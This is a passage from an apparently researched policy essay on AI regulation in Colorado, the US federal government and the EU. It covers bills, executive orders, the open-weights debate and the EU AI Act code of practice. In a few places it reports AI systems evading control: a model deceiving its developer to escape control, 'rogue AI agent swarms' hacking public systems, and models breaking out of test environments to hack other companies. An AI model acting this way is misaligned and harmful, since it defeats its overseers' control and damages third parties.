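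These rights would help a woman whom a landlord's software had confused with someone else, but they would do little about the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The data on each patient could have been accurate, because the mistake was using past spending as a sign of illness. Researchers found the mistake only by comparing thousands of patients, which no individual appeal can do. Impact assessments are meant to make such comparisons. Colorado's law still addresses the ethics community's subject, but the state dropped these assessments, which are that community's main method.

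The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists who testified at the bill's first committee hearing. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill, while Data & Society, Consumer Reports and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted changes. No AI safety organisation appears on the list. The ethics and safety communities were serving different clients, which Abbott calls client differentiation, and neither gave the other much help.

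In early December 2026 the new law had not yet taken effect. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to organisations of every size, unlike California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), while EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. xAI may also return to court. Its agreement with the state gives it 28 days after the rules are final to ask a judge to block enforcement temporarily (The Gazette, 2026).

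### Why did the laws come out weaker?

Disagreement among experts gave Newsom a respectable reason for his veto. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Li and LeCun opposed it, so he could have cited a famous scientist for either decision. But experts were just as divided a year later, when he signed SB 53. Their disagreement also explains little about Colorado, where the law lost most of its preventive duties even though the harm it addressed was far better documented than any AI catastrophe.

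Industry lobbying fits the details better. In all three states, legislators or governors removed the provisions that exposed companies to the most liability or could have kept a product off the market, but kept disclosure requirements. In Colorado, the sponsor openly blamed the industry for the collapse of the 2025 deal, though the sponsor's bill had just failed, so this was not a neutral account. Lobbying did not decide everything, since SB 1047 passed both houses by wide margins despite the lobbying against it. Some objections were also reasonable. For example, a small employer that buys hiring software can't easily find out how the developer trained it.

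The governors' own calculations best explain the timing. In each state the legislature passed a stronger measure and a Democratic governor vetoed it, weakened it or pressed for its revision. Lamont's threat in Connecticut is a fourth case. Governors have to answer for jobs and the budget, and Polis put the cost of the 2024 law to the state government at up to $6 million a year. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Polis also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that he opposed this kind of regulation on principle and wasn't just yielding to pressure.

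Lobbying and a governor's own calculations are hard to separate, because a lobbyist's best argument is that a law will drive away jobs or lose the governor votes. Dated drafts would help show whether lobbying was decisive. It probably wasn't if Newsom's staff had prepared a veto before the companies' campaign began. It probably was if Hochul's amendments matched text that companies had sent her office. To test the role of experts, an investigator could look for briefings that changed a governor's mind, or compare these bills with others on which scientists disagreed just as much but no large industry objected.

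## What did the contest do to policy in Washington?

Congress has never passed a general law on AI. Its main action has been the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Presidents have made most other federal AI policy by executive order. A new president can cancel those orders on the first day in office, so every settlement between the three communities in Washington has been temporary.

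### Biden's order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave each community something. For the safety community, it created the first federal duties for developers of frontier models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report any training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests found. No known model had been trained with that much computation, but California's legislators later used the same threshold in SB 1047.

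Biden addressed the ethics community's concerns by telling agencies to give landlords, benefit offices and federal contractors guidance on avoiding discrimination by algorithms. In March 2024 the White House budget office added a stricter rule for the government's own systems. From that December, agencies using AI in ways that affected people's rights had to assess its impact and test it for discrimination, or stop using it.

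The open-source community got a study of models with public weights. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on their risks and benefits, which officially put openness in question but also postponed any restriction.

In Abbott's terms, the order was a division of labour. Different offices handled frontier models, civil rights and open weights, so the order could work without the communities agreeing.

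### The Commerce Department's report on open weights

The Commerce Department published its report in July 2024. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration had asked for public comments and weighed the marginal risk of publishing model weights against the benefits, much as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. The agency concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be necessary. It advised the government to collect evidence on open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one.

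Open-source advocates got the result they wanted, and safety researchers kept the principle that some models might be too dangerous to publish. The Biden administration followed the same approach in its last full week, in January 2025, when it put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published models. The Trump administration withdrew those controls in May.

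Monitoring is difficult in practice because nobody can recall published weights. Officials would have to spot the danger in closed models, which usually reach a given ability first. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests they would have about four months' warning. In that time, the government would have to recognise the danger, then write and enforce a restriction, which a developer in Beijing could ignore.

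### What Trump removed and what he kept

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The safety community lost the order's reporting requirements. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but had not finalized it. The ethics community lost the White House's support for its civil rights agenda. The open-source community lost least, since the July report had not asked for restrictions. But the government also lost a source of the information it would need for monitoring.

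The ethics community lost fewer procedural protections than the revocation suggests. In April 2025 the budget office kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" uses of AI by federal agencies. A separate order from Trump that month did more damage. It told agencies to stop, as far as they could, enforcing rules against unintended discrimination, and most of the faults that ethics researchers have measured are unintended.

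In July 2025 the White House published an action plan that praised open models for letting start-ups and researchers work without depending on a closed provider, and proposed giving both groups better access to computing power. For safety researchers, the plan promised research on interpretability and control and government tests for national security risks, but it imposed no duty on any company. It also directed the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

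Trump signed the order against "woke AI" on the same day. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading threat to both qualities. Trump took up the ethics community's concern about bias in AI but reversed its view of the cause. Under the order, an engineer who adjusts a model to treat groups more equally may be introducing the bias that the government wants to keep out.

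### The defeat of the moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by one vote. Some members had not noticed the ban, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about it.

The Senate planned to pass the bill by a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Under that procedure's Byrd rule, senators can strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get round this rule, the Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to the main federal broadband programme, so that states would have to comply to get money from it, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

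Groups that agreed on little else opposed the ban because each had state laws to defend. Civil rights groups wanted to keep laws on discrimination, unions wanted to keep limits on automated management, and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted rules for chatbots. AI safety groups wanted the new state bills on frontier models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Michigan as the three most significant. All three would make large developers publish safety protocols. Dario Amodei also opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and forty state attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors objected to it. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta supported a single national policy.

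Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and on copying artists' voices. Blackburn then withdrew, saying it did not protect children and musicians well enough. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

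The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost, so the vote does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. The order of events also suggests that concerns about children, musicians and states' rights moved the decisive Republicans more than extinction or algorithmic discrimination did. The ethics and safety communities helped to build the opposition, but there is little sign that either could have won without the ban's other opponents.

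Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to achieve part of the ban's aim without Congress. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. The following April, the Justice Department sought to join xAI's lawsuit against that law.

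A president cannot override a state law by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety. The exemption was politically astute because it offered the most popular part of the July coalition what it wanted and left state laws on discrimination and catastrophic risk open to being overridden.

### The White House changes course

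*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how far the federal government had moved since 2023, when OpenAI was openly asking for licences for powerful models. By 2025 federal officials were fighting states that tried to regulate frontier AI at all.

That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). This was close to what safety researchers had wanted in 2023, though compliance was voluntary.

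The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, in law and create a category of "independent verification organizations" to check developers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, would count some incidents as critical before anyone is hurt, but would leave out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

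In return, Congress would for three years override state laws on the development of frontier models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists rules on training, evaluation and release among the laws that Congress would override. States would keep their laws on how people use AI, and DLA Piper's *US Federal* gives the example of rules for companion chatbots. The draft therefore proposed another division of labour, in which Washington would handle the safety community's problem and the states would handle most of what concerned ethics and child-safety groups.

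Hardly anyone outside Congress was satisfied with the trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In an article carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophe and loss of control. But he opposed overriding state laws because states had done far more on "child safety and consumer protections". If DLA Piper reads the draft correctly, most of those laws would have survived, so his argument was more useful for building a coalition than as legal analysis. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, had a stronger objection. He called the draft the best federal framework proposed for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

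Obernolte and Trahan responded on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, by introducing its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that speed as surprising. Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republicans and three Democrats behind the bill. Developers' duties would increase with their size and would include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that liked the bill, said it would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

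### Open weights in 2026

In 2024, officials asked whether publishing weights was too dangerous. By July 2026, when Huang shared the open-weights letter, they were mainly asking whether Americans should use weights that a Chinese company had published.

The safety case for restricting American open models made little progress in Congress. In the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan proposed helping the people who maintain important open-source software and studying how to secure model weights and open-source infrastructure. Their proposal is much closer to the Commerce Department's 2024 advice than to a ban.

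Companies have also become the most active defenders of openness in Washington. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had asked Congress to protect access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries. This argument does not depend on outside inspection making models safer. It also does little for ethics researchers, since a company can save money on a model without learning anything about its training data.

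### The calls for action in September

Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed gave existing bills new support. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from different parties, promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch".

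In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had already hacked into public websites and systems, rather than relying on predictions of extinction. This matters for the old quarrel about present and future harms because senators could now name recent cases of loss of control. An ethics researcher could accept those cases and still ask why politicians had taken up computer intrusions so much faster than wrongful denials of benefits.

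The Republican leadership did not act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills had passed committee between the start of summer and 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

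Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Vice President Vance presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with companies than regulate them, according to Robles (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

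Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

In Abbott's terms, Trump publicly rejected the safety community's diagnosis, that AI might escape human control, but adopted some of its treatments, including tests before release and outside audits. Hacking and competition with China gave him other reasons for the same measures. The safety community got part of what it wanted, but intelligence and economic officials took charge of the measures and can drop the audits if their priorities change.

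### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were furious, one of them "viscerally angry", and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

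The draft shows what a company asked for in private, which is evidence that the dispute over company motives usually lacks. It counts against the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its competitors, and better fits the milder form of capture that Yew and Judge describe. But a draft is an opening position, and Anthropic may have thought that nothing stronger could pass. The reaction also shows that the safety community and its favourite company are separate enough to fight in public.

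### Three bills in December

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI before it, none of them law. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

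| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff placed inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, tests before internal or external use, power to block |
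| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties, with one Republican |

All three adopt the safety community's diagnosis. In September, Schiff had written about the "existential threat to humankind" and about developers losing control of AI agents (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Announcing the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

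The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, and only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

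Judging by the safety community's standard, Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI draft as the strongest of the three. Their publication's main funder is also a leading funder of AI safety. A civil rights lawyer would probably ask first what each bill does for a job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm.

#### Who would get to evaluate

The choice of evaluator will matter as much as the choice of risk. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts, private organisations would do the testing and could gain authority like that of financial auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, defended it in an endorsement of the July bill collected by Capitol Releases, saying he expects "a competitive market of independent verifiers" to keep up with technology that changes faster than any law. But verifiers who compete for developers' business may be lenient, as Yew and Judge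 feared, so much depends on who chooses them and who pays them.

Under the SAFE AI draft, government employees would do the testing and would not depend on developers' fees. But they would have to match the companies' knowledge on government pay, and many would probably come from the companies or hope to join them later. In either case, the people with the most relevant experience work in AI safety. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills reserves a role for specialists in discrimination or for people whom AI systems have harmed. The safety community would get much closer to full jurisdiction over frontier models than it did in California or New York.

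#### What the bills mean for open weights

Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor Jacobs's announcement mentions open weights, but the bills' general powers would affect them differently. The revised FRONTIER Act looks the mildest, because a developer could publish weights without meeting a federal safety standard, as long as the government did not intervene first. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval, which could be harder to get for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

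Like SB 1047, the SAFE AI draft raises the difficult question of whether the original developer is liable if a customer modifies an open model and it then breaks into a hospital's computers. Open-source advocates therefore have reason to look closely at how each bill defines "developer" and "release", even if its sponsors never intended to restrict openness.

#### What they leave to the states

All three bills protect people from present harms mainly by leaving stronger state laws alone. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. This is a considerable win for the coalition that defeated the moratorium, because a year earlier Republican leaders were trying to override most state AI laws. But the bills give the ethics community nothing new. Tenants in Colorado would keep their right to an explanation, but the bills wouldn't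 extend it to tenants in states without such a law.

SAFE's liability rule might help some people harmed now, depending on what counts as an unintended action. It would most clearly cover an agent that hacks a stranger's computer, and less clearly cover a landlord's software that does what the landlord wanted and treats one group of applicants unfairly.

### How partisan is AI?

Bristow and colleagues warned in 2023 that sorting people into camps could make AI risk a partisan issue. By 2026, the partisan divide varied by subject. The parties were far apart on discrimination, as the cancelled civil rights provisions and the order on "woke AI" show. They were closest on open weights, where officials under both Biden and Trump declined to restrict American open models.

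Republicans were divided over catastrophic risk. Hawley, Moran and Maloy supported federal rules, while Johnson and Trump resisted them. Obernolte's case shows that a bill's details can matter more than agreement about the risk. He led the July FRONTIER Act, which overrode some state laws, but had not joined the revised version, which does not. Trahan said they were still talking. Transformer expects Democrats to control Congress from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors will still need Republican support.

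Votes would be better evidence than speeches and sponsor lists, but there are very few. The 99 to 1 vote is almost useless for comparing the parties, and the House held no floor vote on the bills that passed committee during the summer.

The parties also rely on different research. In a study cited by Tran and colleagues, Furnas and colleagues looked at the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each party. Only 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides. Some of that gap must be because the parties care about different topics, and the study was not specifically about AI. Still, a committee that hears only its own party's experts could easily mistake their agreement for a scientific consensus.

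### Who gives regulators their evidence?

If one of the three bills passes, the Commerce Department will have to write much of the detail. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which they must consider before issuing the final rule. Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study of 2,664 comments, chosen from 13,698, gives some idea of what the department would receive. The researchers used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. When they checked it against comments they had marked by hand, it found about 90 per cent of the sentences that cited something, and about 82 per cent of its choices were correct.

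A typical business comment cited about four sources. In a statistical comparison that allowed for comment length and for repeat comments from the same organisation, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and government bodies 2.2 times as many. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did.

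Tran and colleagues point out that this is awkward for companies that ask legislators to wait for better evidence. But a company can leave the citing of sources to its trade association. Associations and coalitions cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A count of citations also can't measure the value of information that only a developer has, such as how often its model evades a safeguard in testing.

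Many commenters promoted their own work, but 38 of 779 accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own material. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most, but in their table of research papers, 40 per cent of the works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. Businesses stood out because 64 per cent of their own papers had not passed peer review when they cited them, though that figure is based on only 117 citations.

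It is also uncertain how much comments change final rules. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on them. They also cite Love's study of 854 rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies may often answer comments to protect themselves in court.

Readers also can't tell from the study which of the three communities' evidence on AI risk regulators mostly see, because it sorts commenters by the kind of organisation they belong to. A civil rights group and an AI safety institute both count as civil society, and an open-source developer might count as a business. Tran and colleagues also discarded comments shorter than two pages, including 8,327 from individuals. That is reasonable in a study of citations, but it removes most of the people who wrote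 in without an organisation behind them, and ethics researchers have long argued that regulators need to hear from people like them.

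## What did the contest do to policy in Europe and to national AI institutes?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a general law on AI that no single politician can cancel. The US Congress has passed no such law. One part of the Act deals with how organisations use AI, and another with what the most capable models can do.

### Two diagnoses in one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the Commission borrowed its method from product safety law and sorted AI into four levels of risk. The EU bans unacceptable uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies may sell systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, only if they manage the risks, check their data for bias and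 allow for human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must identify themselves as machines, and minimal-risk systems face no special requirements. This approach is close to the ethics community's view that harm depends on who uses a system on whom.

General-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT didn't fit the rules, because their developers don't choose what customers do with them. Both the ethics and safety communities wanted the rules to cover these models, though they didn't agree on the danger. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and dozens of researchers, including Gebru, argued that developers should be responsible for faults that other companies inherit from their models. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, largely because it was concerned about what such systems might become able to do.

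### The revolt of November 2023

The European Parliament voted for duties on developers of "foundation models" in June 2023, and then had to negotiate with the member governments. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how the talks broke down on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating foundation models at a technical meeting. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

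Later that month, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described the three governments' alternative, codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Developers would publish technical information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reported the governments' reasoning that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Andrew Ng and Governor Newsom made much the same argument in California a year later. In Europe, the three governments used the act's focus on uses, which suited the ethics community, as a reason to let developers regulate themselves.

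The French start-up Mistral, founded that April, had the most to gain. It published open-weight models and presented itself as Europe's answer to OpenAI. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' "sudden U-turn" to pressure from national AI companies, including Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Such a sudden change after lobbying suggests industry influence, although the governments also had their own reasons to want a European AI industry. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Some members of Parliament who had heard Mistral argue for European independence felt misled.

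Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's laws.

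The open-source community got an exemption from transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption covers developers of open-source models unless their models pose systemic risk. These developers must still meet the copyright duties and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences limit use based on the number of users, as Meta's licence for Llama did.

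The exemption is most useful to developers of small models, which worry safety researchers least. A volunteer group that publishes a small model saves some paperwork, but a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model must meet the same systemic-risk duties as a closed developer. Publishing the weights may also make those duties harder to meet. Ethics researchers gained something from the compromise too, because even exempt developers must reveal what kinds of data they used.

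### How the list of systemic risks was settled

The act left open what a developer has to do about systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to comply, and nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio on technical ways to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on companies' internal governance.

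Bareis and colleagues treat Bengio's appointment as a sign that fear of existential risk was influencing European policy. The code's contents partly support this reading. According to the European Commission, 16 of the 18 commitments in the third draft concerned safety and security. But those 16 applied only to models with systemic risk, and Bengio shared responsibility for them with the other chairs and vice-chairs.

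The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, named six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

The drafters later moved discrimination elsewhere. Torchio and Goodger date the change to the second draft, that December, which separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights to a list of risks that developers could consider but did not have to select.

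The dispute depended on the legal definition of a systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The drafters did not count discrimination as specific to the most advanced models, because a weak model can also reject job applicants unfairly. Helping someone build a biological weapon fits the definition more easily, because a weak model would be of little use.

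The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the same definition names harm to fundamental rights. It would be odd for legislators to name a kind of harm that their definition hardly ever covers. Apart from the word "specific", which favours the drafters, the definition favours CDT's reading. CDT also argued that a model's reach matters as well as its abilities, because many other products are built on the largest models. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. That finding counts against the drafters' reasoning, though it shows that prejudice grows with scale, not that it appears only in the most advanced models.

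The drafters also said that other laws dealt better with these risks, but those laws leave gaps. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, and the tool marks down applicants with foreign names. The company must manage the risks it can reduce through the tool's design, but it can't retrain somebody else's model. The EU's Digital Services Act wouldn't help, because it requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

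The drafters' remaining argument was that the code should, for practical reasons, resemble the safety frameworks many AI companies already used. Civil society groups replied, in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Safety researchers inside the companies had helped develop such frameworks, so the safety community's list of dangers probably reached Brussels partly through company practice.

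Not all safety organisations welcomed this. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which campaign for strict rules on frontier models, signed the letter alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. Experts from different fields also agreed on some remedies. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields ranging from AI safety to discrimination. Of 27 measures, incident reporting, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release stood out as effective and feasible.

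Companies mostly wanted fewer requirements. Foreign companies in particular opposed strict measures on copyright and risk, and some threatened not to sign. The Trump administration also pressed the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that industry had privileged access to meetings. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that a participant in a civil society workshop argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI. But in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumers' organisation BEUC praised the chairs for being open to suggestions.

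The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), published that July, requires developers always to assess four risks: the weapons listed in the first draft, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and discrimination is one of many examples the code gives, alongside privacy, the environment and "non-human welfare". This was a better result for the ethics community than the March draft, but a worse one than the first draft. The code still ranks systemic risks by making four of them compulsory, although Torchio and Goodger welcomed it for no longer ranking them.

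The final code also dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, but kept outside evaluation for most new models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Why did only one half start on time?

The EU amended the act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
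|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI made to produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The half of the act that matches the ethics community's diagnosis therefore starts 12 to 16 months late, while the half closest to the safety community's diagnosis kept its timetable, as the National Law Review confirms. This difference may not mean that the safety community had more influence than the ethics community.

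Late standards explain the difference better. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties by following technical standards from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which expected to need up to three years to write them. Model developers could follow the code of practice, which was ready three weeks before their duties began. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's proposed delays as an acknowledgement that compliance must be technically and institutionally feasible.

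Enforcement was behind schedule too. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, but national authorities handle most high-risk uses. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

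Industry pressure alone can't explain why legislators delayed the rules for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both. But pressure may explain why legislators chose delay over another remedy. The Commission could have requested an interim code of practice for hiring software, as it had for models. Internal papers from 2025 would show whether officials considered one and who objected.

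The amendment was only a partial defeat for people concerned with present harms. It bans apps that undress people in photographs, and the Commission's proposal included a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. An auditor can't easily check a system for racial bias without data on race.

The delay also weakened the drafters' argument that other laws would deal with discrimination. The main one was the high-risk part of the AI Act. Until December 2027, the maker of the recruitment tool has no high-risk duties, and the developer of its underlying model may decide that bias is not a systemic risk. Rejected applicants can still use Europe's older discrimination and data protection laws if they find out what happened.

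### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The amendment also gave the office sole charge of AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

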